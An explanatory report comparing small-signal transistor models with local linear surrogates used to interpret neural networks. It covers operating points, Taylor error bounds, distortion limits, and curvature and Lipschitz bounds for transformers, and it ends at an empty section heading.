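# Do small-signal circuit models justify local linear surrogates of neural networks?

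## What are an operating point and a local linear surrogate?

Linearisation means replacing a curve with a straight line that stays close to it near a chosen point. Much of analog electronics relies on it, because diodes and transistors respond to voltage along curves, and the equations for a circuit of such devices are hard to solve. The engineer chooses a set of steady voltages and currents, called the operating point, and replaces each device's curve with its tangent there. The engineer then solves the resulting linear circuit, called the small-signal equivalent, whose solutions hold for signals that are small enough.

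Researchers who study trained neural networks use a similar method. A network is also a nonlinear map from inputs to outputs, with far too many parts to follow by hand, but near a particular input a linear map may stand in for the network or part of it. This linear map is called a local linear surrogate. The operating point is the input together with the internal values the network computes from it. Engineers have good reason to trust small-signal models, but it is less obvious whether that gives anyone a reason to trust local linear surrogates of networks.

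### One curve and its tangent

Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Incremental Analysis*, teach the method with a light-emitting diode (LED) that sends music over a beam of light. The LED's brightness is proportional to the current through it, and the receiver is linear, but the current i grows exponentially with the voltage v across the LED: i = a·e^(bv), where a and b are constants of the device. If the music signal directly sets v, the curve stretches the signal's upward swings and compresses its downward ones.

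The designer fixes this by shrinking the music and adding it to a constant voltage V. This voltage alone drives a constant current I = a·e^(bV), and the pair (V, I) is the operating point. The music then moves the LED only a short way along the curve to either side of that point. edX's *Incremental Analysis*, an online version of the lecture, calls this a "disciplined use of a circuit". The phrase fits because the designer has changed the signal to suit the model.

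Over that short stretch the curve looks nearly straight, and the line that matches it best right at the operating point is the tangent. Its slope is the derivative: the change in current divided by the change in voltage, in the limit as the change shrinks to nothing. For the exponential the slope works out as bI, so a small change Δv in voltage produces a change in current of about bI·Δv. The full Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out:

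Δi = bI·Δv + ½b²I·Δv² + smaller terms

The second term comes from the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. It grows with the square of the signal, so it is much smaller than the linear term at first but eventually exceeds it as the signal grows.

Suppose I is 10 mA and b is 25 per volt. For a 4 mV signal, the tangent predicts that the current will increase by 1 mA, and the actual increase is 1.05 mA. For a 40 mV signal, the tangent predicts an increase of 10 mA, but the actual increase is 17.2 mA. The same tangent is less accurate in the second case because the signal moves the LED farther from its operating point.

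The slope is also specific to its operating point. Doubling I doubles the slope. Dawson, in *Device Physics and Modeling*, gives students a device whose current follows a sine curve and asks them to choose a steady voltage that makes the gain positive. The sine's slope can be positive, zero or negative depending on the voltage chosen, so linear models of the same device can differ even in the direction of the effect.

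The tangent relates changes in voltage to changes in current. Doubling the small signal added to V roughly doubles the small current added to I, but doubling the total voltage does not double the total current.

### Several inputs at once

Most systems have many inputs and outputs, so there is a slope for each pair of input and output. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes at one point. The entry in row r and column c is the rate at which output r changes when only input c changes. Multiplying the Jacobian by a list of small input changes gives the predicted output changes. When one system feeds another, the Jacobian of the whole is the product of the two Jacobians, each evaluated at the input its system receives.

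Curvature also becomes a table, the Hessian, which includes interactions between inputs. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, whose values are 2 and 3. The slopes are then 3 and 2. If both inputs rise by 1, the linear prediction is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, but the true output is 12. The prediction is off by 1 because each input changes the output's slope with respect to the other, and the slopes at a single point don't include that effect.

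### What a circuit designer gets from it

Pedro, Root and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Circuit Simulation and Modeling*, define a linear system as one that obeys superposition, which they split into two properties. Additivity means that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. Homogeneity means that multiplying the input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. Superposition is the main benefit of linearity because it lets an engineer break a complicated signal into simple pieces, work out the response to each and add up the results, even for signals that nobody has tried yet.

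Superposition holds only approximately for the LED, and the approximation gets worse as the signals grow. One 4-millivolt signal adds 1.05 mA, and two together add 2.21 mA, which is close to the sum of 2.10 mA. One 40-millivolt signal adds 17.2 mA, but two together add 63.9 mA, well above the sum of 34.4 mA.

Linear models also summarize a circuit in a few useful numbers, such as gain and input resistance. The lecture *Response to small perturbations of circuit's excitation* presents gain as the slope of the curve of output against input at the operating point. Input resistance is a small change in input voltage divided by the change in current it causes. For small signals, the LED above behaves like a resistor of 1/(bI), or 4 ohms. *Incremental (Small Signal) Analysis*, a teaching handout, adds that linear models allow the use of Thévenin's theorem, which lets a designer replace a large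 linear block with one source and one impedance. The handout also warns that the solution is worthless if the actual signal isn't small, and that how small it must be depends on the accuracy the designer needs.

Pedro and colleagues point out that an amplifier draws its extra output power from a finite power supply, so its gain has to fall past some input level. Better engineering can't remove this limit. An amplifier is linear only in its response to small disturbances.

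### The parts of a neural network

A basic neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds some constants, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Without the activation function, the whole chain would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix and adding some constants, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything that one layer couldn't.

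The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is one for positive inputs, zero for negative inputs, and undefined at zero. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces, and Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that similar inputs can share one Jacobian if they fall in the same piece. All the nonlinearity is at the borders between pieces. Inside a piece the second derivatives are exactly zero, so they don't indicate whether a border is near. Newer models mostly use smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU, whose slope changes gradually.

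Nearly all language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each block of the model computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) treats the Jacobian of one such step as the local linear description of the block. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers per position, so this Jacobian has almost 17 million entries for a single position. At the end, a fixed "unembedding" matrix turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes.

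Attention and normalisation, two operations inside the blocks, both break superposition. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. The weights and the vectors both depend on the input, so attention multiplies two changing quantities, like the 2 and 3 above. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the input vector therefore leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so homogeneity fails.

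### What an interpretability researcher wants

An interpretability researcher (someone who tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs) usually asks which inputs or internal components mattered for a given output, and what would have happened had they been different. To answer this, the researcher wants a simplified stand-in for the model that people can read. *Circuit Tracing*, for instance, follows individual computational steps through a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace parts of the original. A linear stand-in is attractive because each input has one coefficient and the effects add up. The drawback, according to Arcadia Science (2025), is that the researcher has to interpret a large collection of linear models, one for each input of interest, instead of one nonlinear network. Arcadia Science also concedes that it is debatable whether linear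 models are the ideal of interpretability.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025), written from a control engineer's perspective, applies the engineering method most literally. Moon fixes an input, calls it the operating point, and runs the network once to get its activations. Each layer's Jacobian is then its weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the activation function at that neuron. Products of these matrices show how strongly each neuron responds to the input and how strongly the output responds to each neuron. Moon combines the two into an importance score.

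The scores change with the operating point, as they would in a circuit. In a toy network with six hidden neurons, the squared sensitivity of the first neuron to the input is 0.470 at the input (0.3, −0.2). Moon reports 0.110 at (−2, −2), where GELU is nearly flat. With the weights printed in the paper, the value there is about 0.002 and a different neuron ranks highest in the first layer, so the shift is larger than Moon reports. Moon acknowledges that the analysis is local but does not measure how far from either input the linear model stays accurate.

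*Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) tests superposition directly inside GPT-2-style language models. It adds one vector to the residual stream, then another, then both, and measures how the scores of two candidate answers shift relative to each other. The main prompt ends with "The capital of Spain is", and the candidates are usually "Madrid" and "London". Over the range shown, the gap between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects stayed mostly below 0.2 of the summed sizes of the separate effects, and it grew for larger additions. So there is a roughly linear zone, but the detailed result covers only one layer, one token position and one pair of directions, and the 0.2 line is a visual reference rather than a tolerance set by an application.

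### The inference, and what "justify" could mean

This report tests the argument that local linear surrogates of neural networks are reliable because they are linear and local, like small-signal models, which are reliable.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because the circuit model may be reliable for reasons other than being linear and local. Designers know the device's curve and choose the operating point. Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *6.002 Circuits and Electronics*, tell students to choose it for the gain and input swing they want. Dawson says engineers pretend the device is linear and then "arrange our design so that we're not punished for our crimes." A researcher who receives a finished network and somebody else's prompt hasn't made any such arrangement. The analogy might still support something weaker than full reliability, and how much it supports depends on which of three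 claims "justify" refers to.

The weakest claim about a local linear surrogate is that it exists. It does for smooth functions, and for ReLU networks it does everywhere except exactly on the borders between linear pieces. It can also be computed. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated exact Jacobians at every layer of three language models, on 1,000 text samples. But existence doesn't make the surrogate useful away from the operating point. Almost any curve an engineer would draw has a tangent, including curves for which the tangent is useless a very short distance away.

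A stronger claim is that the error stays below a stated tolerance throughout a known region, called the validity region. In one dimension, if the second derivative never exceeds M in size within a distance d of the operating point, the tangent is never wrong by more than ½Md² there. For the LED with a 4-millivolt signal, this bound is 0.055 mA, and the true error is 0.052 mA. The guarantee depends on knowing M, which is easy for an exponential but hard for a network with billions of weights. Researchers often report fidelity instead, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. The textbook chapter *LIME*, on a method that fits simple models to samples around one input, uses "local fidelity" in this sense. Good fidelity is evidence for the surrogate, but it covers only the inputs tested, whereas a bound covers every input in the region.

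The most demanding claim is that the surrogate lets the researcher correctly answer the question they asked. A surrogate can be accurate over a wide region and still fail at this. For example, a single ReLU with an input of −1 has a slope of zero, so its local linear surrogate predicts an output of zero for every input. That is exactly right for all inputs below zero, but a researcher who uses the surrogate to find out whether raising the input to 3 changes the output will wrongly conclude that it doesn't, when the output actually rises to 3.

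Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B together from first to last and found an effective rank of 6.7, meaning that only about seven of the 4,096 directions of small change have much effect on the final layer's output. They conclude that this limits how many independent features any single pass through the model can carry. But the Jacobians describe small changes around particular inputs, and how much a pass can carry depends on differences between whole inputs, which are rarely small. The Jacobians alone are therefore not enough to support the conclusion.

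## How is a small-signal equivalent circuit built, and how large may the signal be?

The LED was a single device with one voltage across it. An amplifier has several connected parts, so the engineer has to find the operating point of the whole circuit before taking any tangents. The bipolar transistor is a good example because its current follows a known law, so an engineer can calculate the tangent's error instead of measuring it.

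A bipolar transistor has three terminals, called the base, the emitter and the collector. The voltage between base and emitter controls the current from collector to emitter. In the simplest amplifier, the emitter is grounded and a load resistor connects the collector to the supply. When the collector current rises, the resistor drops more voltage and the collector voltage falls, so a small rise in the base voltage produces a large fall in the collector voltage. The running example, a stage of this kind from The Art of Electronics' *BJT Amplifier Distortion* (2019), has a 20 V supply, a 10 kΩ load and a steady collector current of about 1 mA, which leaves the collector near 10 V.

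### From the circuit to its linear equivalent

The engineer first solves for the circuit's constant voltages and currents with the signal switched off. No steady current passes through a capacitor, so the engineer treats every capacitor as a gap in the circuit and solves the nonlinear equations that remain. If the circuit has several steady states, the linear model will describe only the one the engineer solves for. Engineers call the steady voltages and currents they impose on a device its bias.

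The handout *Incremental (Small Signal) Analysis* lists several ways to find this steady state, including algebra, graphs, iteration on a computer, and assuming that the base-emitter voltage is 0.7 V. That assumption causes little error in an example from Jaeger and Blalock's *Small-Signal Modeling and Linear Amplification* (2012), where 5 V drives the base-emitter junction in series with resistors. If the true junction voltage is 0.65 V, the voltage across the resistors is 4.35 V instead of 4.3 V, and the calculated current is off by only about 1%.

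Next, the engineer replaces each part with a rule that relates small changes in its voltage to small changes in its current:

- A resistor stays as it is, because its voltage and current are already proportional.
- A transistor becomes its tangent at the operating point.
- A constant voltage source becomes a plain wire. Its voltage stays the same whatever current flows, so the change in voltage across it is always zero.
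- A constant current source becomes a gap, because the change in its current is always zero.

Large capacitors that carry the signal in and out also become wires if the signal's frequency is high enough. Stiles (2011), in *Small-Signal Operation and Models*, calculates that a 50 µF capacitor has an impedance below 10 ohms above about 320 Hz.

*Small Signal Circuits* (Agarwal and Lang, 2007) shows why the small-signal circuit keeps the wiring of the original. By Kirchhoff's laws, the voltages around any loop add up to zero, and so do the currents into any junction. Each voltage and current is the sum of a steady part and a signal part. The steady parts obey these laws on their own because they solve the circuit with the signal off, so subtracting them leaves the same equations for the signal parts. This step is exact, so all of the approximation comes from linearizing the devices.

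The last step is to solve the linear circuit and add the result to the steady values. An engineer could instead solve the full nonlinear circuit, take the slope at the end, and get the same linear answer. The University of Twente's *Small-signal equivalent circuits* recommends linearising first, because the nonlinear equations quickly become too complicated to be informative. Properties such as input impedance are also defined only for linear circuits.

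### The transistor's slopes

The collector current follows the same kind of exponential law as the LED's current:

i_C = I_S · exp(v_BE / V_T)

I_S is a tiny constant that differs between transistors. V_T, the thermal voltage, depends only on temperature and is about 25 mV at room temperature. Since 1/V_T takes the place of the LED's constant b, the slope bI becomes I_C/V_T, which engineers call the transconductance:

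g_m = I_C / V_T

At 1 mA this is 1 mA / 25 mV = 40 mA/V. The constant I_S has dropped out, so an engineer who sets the steady current directly doesn't need to know its value. This is convenient because the two computer models of the same transistor type in The Art of Electronics have values of I_S that differ by a factor of about 3,500.

The base also draws a current, equal to the collector current divided by the current gain, β. With β = 100, the resistance to small changes in base voltage is r_π = β / g_m = 2.5 kΩ, as Chew and Chen (2017) derive. The basic hybrid-pi model of the transistor therefore consists of a 2.5 kΩ resistor from base to emitter and a current source between collector and emitter that delivers 40 µA for each millivolt across that resistor. Some engineers call it the Giacoletto model, after L. J. Giacoletto, who published a study of junction transistors in RCA Review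 (1954).

A fuller version adds an output resistance, because the collector current also rises slightly with collector voltage (the Early effect). In one example from Jaeger and Blalock, this resistance is 320 kΩ, in parallel with a load of about 18 kΩ, so leaving it out changes the gain by only about 5%.

In the running example, a 1 mV signal at the base produces 40 µA in the collector, which produces 0.4 V across the 10 kΩ load. The gain is −400, negative because the output falls when the input rises.

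A resistor conducts in both directions and the base-emitter junction in only one, but the resistor can represent the junction because the total current never reverses. The signal only makes a steady forward current somewhat larger or smaller, and over that range the junction responds to rises and falls in the same way. LibreTexts' *Small Signal Models* addresses the same question for a diode.

### The error of the tangent

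For a signal v, the LED's Taylor expansion carries over with 1/V_T in place of b:

i_c = I_C · [ v/V_T + ½(v/V_T)² + ⅙(v/V_T)³ + … ]

The second term is v/(2V_T) times the first, so it is a tenth of the first at 5 mV and half of it at 25 mV. The table compares the tangent with the exact exponential at a steady current of 1 mA.

| Signal at the base | Change predicted by the tangent | Exact change | Size of the tangent's prediction |
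|---|---|---|---|
| +1 mV | +0.040 mA | +0.041 mA | 2% too small |
| +5 mV | +0.200 mA | +0.221 mA | 10% too small |
| −5 mV | −0.200 mA | −0.181 mA | 10% too large |
| +10 mV | +0.400 mA | +0.492 mA | 19% too small |
| −10 mV | −0.400 mA | −0.330 mA | 21% too large |
| +25 mV | +1.000 mA | +1.718 mA | 42% too small |
| −25 mV | −1.000 mA | −0.632 mA | 58% too large |

At −25 mV the tangent predicts that the current stops completely, and for anything lower it predicts a current flowing backwards through the transistor.

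For signals of up to 5 mV in either direction, the bound ½Md² is 0.024 mA and the largest actual error is 0.021 mA.

The percentages depend only on v/V_T. They are the same at 1 µA as at 1 mA, and for any bipolar transistor that follows the exponential law, so textbooks can give a single limit. Jaeger and Blalock require v to be much smaller than 2V_T, which is 50 mV, and take "much smaller" to mean the conventional tenth, or 5 mV. At that limit the collector current swings by 20% of its steady value. When they simulate an amplifier with a 5 mV sine wave, the output looks fine at first glance, but its upper and lower peaks have different heights.

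### What the error does to a signal

For a sine wave, the error takes the form of new frequencies. If v = V sin ωt, the squared term contains sin² ωt, which equals ½ − ½ cos 2ωt. The collector current is then

i_c ≈ I_C · [ (V/V_T) sin ωt + ¼(V/V_T)² − ¼(V/V_T)² cos 2ωt ]

The last term is a tone at twice the signal's frequency, called the second harmonic. Its size divided by the size of the wanted signal is the second-harmonic distortion, V/(4V_T). At 5 mV this is 5%. At 25 mV the formula gives 25% and the full exponential gives 24%, so the formula is still fairly accurate at an amplitude where the tangent is not. Higher terms of the series produce tones at three times the signal's frequency, four times, and so on.

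The middle term is constant. It raises the average collector current by ¼(V/V_T)² of its steady value, if the steady base voltage stays fixed. At 5 mV this is 1%, or 10 µA, which lowers the average collector voltage in the running example by 0.1 V. So the signal shifts the operating point, which the procedure calculated with no signal. The shift is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so it is negligible for small signals, but at 25 mV the average current rises by about a quarter.

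Acceptable distortion depends on the use. Harvey Mudd College's *E157 Lecture 19 Day Plan* lists typical figures for total harmonic distortion, which combines all the harmonics: 10% for telephony, 5% for video, 0.1% for digital radio-frequency power amplifiers and 0.001% for audiophiles. The second harmonic dominates at these signal levels, so inverting the formula gives the largest permitted amplitude, V = 4V_T × distortion. For a plain transistor stage, the limits are 10 mV, 5 mV, 0.1 mV and 1 µV respectively. The range over which the same tangent is valid therefore varies by a factor of 10,000, depending on the tolerance.

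The signal can also be too small. Resistors and transistors generate random noise, and according to course notes from IIT Madras (2006), this noise sets the smallest signal an amplifier can usefully take. A signal of one microvolt may be too close to the noise level.

When a signal is too large for the tangent approximation, engineers sometimes keep the form of the linear circuit but change its parameter values. El-Said (1970), in *Analysis of tuned junction-transistor circuits under large sinusoidal voltages*, makes the hybrid-pi parameters depend on the signal's amplitude, so an equivalent gain replaces the slope at a point.

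### A device with a wider range

The MOSFET, the transistor in nearly all digital chips, also appears in amplifiers. A voltage between its gate and source terminals controls the current into its drain. In the classic textbook model, no current flows until this voltage passes a threshold V_t, and above the threshold the current follows a square law:

i_D = (K/2) · (v_GS − V_t)²

K is a constant of the device. The amount by which the steady gate voltage exceeds the threshold is the overdrive voltage, V_OV. A signal v then changes the current by

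i_d = K·V_OV·v + (K/2)·v²

The expansion has no further terms because the second derivative is the constant K, so the linear model's error is exactly ½Kv² as long as the square law holds. The ratio of the second term to the first is v/(2V_OV), and the second-harmonic distortion is V/(4V_OV), as IIT Madras also finds. These are the bipolar formulas with V_OV in place of V_T.

Jaeger and Blalock limit the signal to 0.2 times the overdrive voltage V_OV. At that limit, the squared term is 10% of the linear one and the second-harmonic distortion is 5%. The same tolerance gives a limit of 5 mV for a bipolar transistor, where the thermal voltage V_T depends only on temperature. A MOSFET's designer can choose V_OV, and a McGraw-Hill textbook summary gives typical MOSFET limits from 100 mV to more than 1 V.

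The wider input range comes with lower gain. Jaeger and Blalock analyze two amplifiers with almost the same steady current, about 0.24 mA, and the same load. The bipolar version has a gain of −151 and accepts inputs up to 5.5 mV, while the MOSFET version has a gain of −8.6 and accepts inputs up to 197 mV. The input range is 36 times wider, but the largest output within the small-signal limit only doubles, from 0.84 V to 1.7 V.

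Designers also have less freedom to raise the overdrive now than in these older examples. According to an appendix from Oxford University Press, supply voltages fell from 5 V in older processes to 1.0 V in the 65-nanometre process, while thresholds fell only from 0.7–0.8 V to 0.3–0.4 V. With an overdrive of 0.2 V, the small-signal limit is 40 mV. The square law is also less accurate for such small devices.

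### How designers keep the signal small

The limits so far apply to the voltage across each device, but the designer usually knows the voltage at the amplifier's input and uses the linear model to relate the two. In the bipolar example above, a tenth of the signal drops across a resistance in series with the source, so the input can be 5.5 mV when the limit across the device is 5 mV. In a larger circuit, the designer makes the same check at every transistor.

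Choosing the bias is one way to keep within the limits. In a bipolar transistor, more steady current reduces distortion when the output has to reach a certain size, though it doesn't raise the 5 mV limit. The distortion can also be written as ¼ · i_c/I_C, where i_c is the peak signal current and I_C is the steady current, so doubling the steady current halves the distortion for the same signal current. But more current through the same load resistor lowers the steady collector voltage, which leaves less room for the output to fall. *A Graphical Approach to BJT Amplifier Design* (Palermo, 2024) plots these requirements as curves of current against load resistance. Gain and distortion set a minimum current, and the downward swing sets a maximum. The designer picks a point in the middle of the region between these curves.

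A resistor between the emitter and ground does much more. When the collector current rises, the voltage across this resistor rises too, and less of the input voltage is left for the junction. Engineers call this emitter degeneration, and it is a local form of negative feedback. If the resistor is R_E, the signal across the junction is approximately

v_be = v / (1 + g_m·R_E)

With R_E = 1 kΩ and g_m = 40 mA/V, g_m·R_E is 40, so the junction receives 1/41 of the input. An input of 200 mV puts 4.9 mV across the junction. The gain falls by the same factor, from 400 to 9.8.

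The distortion falls as well. Palermo derives the second-harmonic distortion with an emitter resistor:

HD2 = ¼ · (i_c/I_C) · 1/(1 + g_m·R_E)

For a 2 V output in the running example, i_c is 0.2 mA. The distortion is 5% without the emitter resistor and 0.12% with it, although the wanted signal across the junction is the same size in both cases. The extra current caused by the curve also flows through R_E, producing a voltage that opposes that current. The resistor therefore cancels most of the error, as well as letting the amplifier accept a larger input.

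The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the degeneration that brings the second harmonic down to a chosen level. *Transistor input distortion and emitter degeneration* (Daugherty, 1965) gives a method for this. For the same 2 V output with a second harmonic of 0.1%, 1 + g_m·R_E must be 50, so R_E must be about 1.2 kΩ.

The Art of Electronics simulates both circuits over a much larger swing. With the emitter grounded, the slope of the output curve varied from nearly zero to more than 500 as the input swept across its range. With a 1 kΩ emitter resistor, the slope was 9.8 at an output of 2 V, 9.68 at 10 V and 8.81 at 18 V. Calculating the gain by hand as the load resistance divided by R_E + V_T/I_C gives almost the same values: 9.9, 9.8 and 8.9. The gain varies little with the resistor in place because only V_T/I_C changes with the signal, and R_E is much larger.

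Designers can also make errors cancel. In a differential amplifier, two matched transistors share a fixed total current, so one gains the current the other loses. The resulting curve is symmetrical about the operating point, so it produces no second harmonic, but it still bends. In the simulation, the gain of such a pair was about 180 for inputs under 10 mV and 47% lower at 50 mV. Desoer and Wong (1968), in *Small-signal behavior of nonlinear lumped networks*, prove that a similar arrangement, the push-pull connection, reduces distortion from capacitors and inductors as well as from resistors.

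Combining these methods can make an amplifier extremely linear. The tenth and last circuit in The Art of Electronics had a measured distortion of 0.01% at an output swing of 25 V peak to peak, with no feedback around the whole amplifier. A single transistor with a grounded emitter exceeds that distortion at an input of about 10 µV. The methods require extra components and, as the University of Twente notes for feedback in general, use more power and lower the maximum frequency.

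### From small inputs to small errors over time

All these calculations assume the circuit responds instantly. Real circuits contain capacitors and inductors, which store energy, so an error at one moment affects what happens next. Small errors might then build up until the signals are no longer small.

Desoer and Wong prove that if the linearised circuit meets certain conditions, a sufficiently small input keeps the circuit's state within a bounded distance of the operating point for all time, and that distance shrinks to zero as the input does. Some condition of this kind is necessary because even a tiny disturbance grows in a circuit that is about to start oscillating.

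In *The 'frozen operating point' method of small-signal analysis*, Desoer and Peikari (1970) describe a further result from the same work. Under certain conditions, the relative difference between the exact and linear responses also goes to zero. This is a stronger property because the response itself is shrinking too. They extend the method to a bias that changes slowly with time. The engineer may treat the operating point as frozen at each moment, but has to add a correction term to the equations. They also note that engineers can often check the assumptions by inspecting the frozen circuit.

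### Where the model stops working

**Cutoff and saturation.** When the base voltage is too low, the transistor is in cutoff and carries almost no current. When the collector voltage has fallen nearly to the emitter voltage, the transistor is in saturation and the output can fall no further. Stiles shows that the slope of output against input is close to zero in both regions. In the simulation of the running example, the gain at the operating point was 342, so the tangent predicts an output of about 45 V at an input of −100 mV, although the supply is only 20 V. At about +21 mV, the output had almost reached zero, but the tangent still predicts more than 3 V.

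Lecture slides from TU Delft distinguish weak distortion, which the first three terms of the series describe well enough, from clipping, in which a transistor reaches one of these limits. Feedback can't correct clipping, because it works only while the transistor responds to its input, and a clipped transistor doesn't. One of the low-distortion designs in The Art of Electronics has a linear range at a gain of 25, but if the input is too large, the output starts moving in the opposite direction.

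The linear model does not predict any of this. McGraw-Hill cautions students about SPICE, the standard circuit simulation program. SPICE's "ac analysis" uses the small-signal equivalent, so users can set the input to 1 V for convenience. For the running example, the program would then report an output of 342 V. Its "transient analysis" uses the full nonlinear equations and would show the clipping.

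**Bias drift.** The slopes are right only for the steady current at which the engineer calculated them. That current may depend on β, which varies with temperature and between transistors of the same type. *ECE4430 Review I* (Allen, 2002) gives the temperature effect as about 0.7% per degree Celsius, so a 30-degree rise increases β by roughly a fifth. Palermo simulated a stage designed for about 80 µA and found steady currents of 53, 78 and 116 µA for β values of 70, 110 and 200. The transconductance varies in proportion to the current.

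More emitter resistance helps here too. When Palermo added a resistor with about 1 V across it, the three currents were 69, 79 and 88 µA. A designer who wants both a stable bias and a high gain can connect a capacitor across this resistor. The steady current still passes through the resistor, while the signal passes through the capacitor, which impedes it less.

The basic hybrid-pi model has only a resistor and a current source, so it predicts the same gain at every frequency. Real transistors store charge at their junctions, and moving that charge takes time. Engineers model this with small capacitances, whose values also depend on the bias. Without them, the model fails at high frequencies, however small the signal. Published models therefore often come with a frequency range. Middlebrook's *A New Junction-Transistor High-Frequency Equivalent Circuit* states that its circuit is valid from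 steady current up to twice the transistor's cutoff frequency.

The error bounds also assume that the engineer has the right equation for the device. The exponential law is a simplified form of the Ebers-Moll model of 1954, and *An Integral Charge Control Model of Bipolar Transistors* (1970) was an attempt to improve on that model's approximations. Parameter values can also be wrong. The first simulation of the running example in *The Art of Electronics* gave a gain of 200 instead of the 400 predicted by the formula, because the simulator's generic transistor model included 23 ohms of internal emitter resistance. The manufacturer's data sheet implied little more than 1 ohm. A better model gave a gain of 340.

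In the first simulation, the program linearised correctly, but the curve it linearised was wrong, so a smaller signal would have given the same wrong gain. The error came to light because a formula had already given the expected answer. Later in the same chapter, the differential amplifier was measured on a test bench, and the measured curve closely matched the simulated one.

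## Which parts of the circuit argument carry over to a neural network?

The small-signal method rests on Taylor's theorem, which applies to any sufficiently smooth function, whether it describes a transistor or a neural network. The theorem guarantees a tangent approximation and gives a formula for its error. Circuit engineers can use that formula well because they know the equation for the device, keep the signal small, hold the operating point steady with a power supply and work with few variables at a time. Someone linearizing a trained network has these advantages only in part, or not at all.

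### Taylor's theorem with many inputs

Suppose a function f takes n numbers and returns one, such as a language model's score for one token. Let x be the operating point and δ the list of changes to the n inputs. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of n slopes at x, and H is the Hessian. Then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(ξ)δ

where ξ is some point on the straight line from x to x + δ. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) applies the theorem to networks in this form. The equation is exact, but the theorem doesn't reveal where ξ is, so the user needs a limit on the curvature along the whole line. If the curvature never exceeds M in any direction, at any point within a distance d of x, then for every change no longer than d

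size of the tangent's error ≤ ½M‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a function has several outputs, each has its own bound. For example, M is 1 for the product of two inputs. Raising the inputs from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4 makes ‖δ‖² equal to 2, so the bound is 1. The tangent gives 11 and the true product is 12, so the error equals the bound.

The GELU activation, the softmax that produces attention weights, and normalisation with a small constant in the denominator all have as many derivatives as the theorem needs. A transformer built from them therefore has a tangent at every input, and the claim that it has a local linear surrogate is as well founded as the same claim about a circuit.

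Showing that the error stays below a stated tolerance requires a value for M, the limit on the curvature. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives the same bound for the log-odds that a language model shows some behaviour, around an operating point such as the midpoint between the average activations of two classes. It concludes that the log-odds are nearly linear in a sufficiently small neighbourhood. But it assumes that a limit on the curvature exists without giving a number, so the neighbourhood could be any size.

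### Knowing the curve in advance

A network's weights specify its equations exactly, and they don't vary with temperature or between copies. A researcher who has them can therefore compute the network's response correctly, whereas a circuit designer can be misled by a simulator that has the wrong emitter resistance for a transistor. The difficulty is deriving M from billions of weights.

A neural network's closest equivalent to a device law is a bound on its curvature, which is easy to find when the network has a single hidden layer. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that the Hessian of such a network is the product of the first layer's transposed weights, a diagonal matrix, and the first layer's weights. Each diagonal entry is an output weight multiplied by the second derivative of the activation function at that neuron. Only this second derivative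 depends on the input, and its limits are known. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, its absolute value never exceeds 0.77. A tanh neuron with input weight w and output weight u therefore adds a curvature of at most 0.77·|u|·w², whatever the input.

Deeper networks need a rule for combining the layers. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) derives one and uses it to certify the errors of both the tangent and a second-order version of it. The paper tests the method on a network that steers a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, three outputs and about 1,300 weights. The program bounds the output over a region, splits the region if the bound is too loose, and repeats. At a tolerance of 0.01, tangents with certified errors needed about 908,000 pieces, and adding second-order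 information cut this to about 120,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the figures were about 1.6 million and 435,000. Engineers can therefore get a guarantee for a learned model, but even this small network needed more than 100,000 operating points.

Entesari and Fazlyab also give the distance at which the tangent stops helping. The crudest guarantee ignores the gradient at x and uses only L, an upper limit on the slope anywhere. The guarantee based on the tangent is tighter only up to a distance of 2(L − ‖∇f(x)‖)/M from x, because beyond that the allowance for curvature outweighs the benefit of using the gradient.

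For large models these limits can become extremely loose, because the usual method multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input. If each layer can double a change, the limit for 30 layers is a factor of about a billion. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an error bound for ReLU networks that grows exponentially with depth unless training holds each layer's maximum amplification at one. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports results for transformers trained with a provable limit on their slope. With a limit below 10, a model with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the limit had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. The model's actual slopes are presumably far smaller, but any guarantee has to be calculated from the limit.

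Standard attention adds its own problem, because no limit on its slope holds for all inputs, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. For example, suppose each position holds one number, and the weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a constant. When xᵢ is zero, all the weights are equal and the output is the average of the numbers. If a is positive, a small rise in xᵢ shifts weight towards the larger numbers. The slope of the output is about a times the variance of the numbers. If half of the other numbers are 1 and half are −1, the variance is about 1. If they are 10 and −10 instead, it is about 100, so the slope is about a hundred times steeper.

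There is a limit on how much attention can amplify a change in its inputs if the inputs stay within a known size. Most current transformers normalise vectors before attention, which restricts their size. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that the known limits also grow with the length of the text.

### Keeping the signal small

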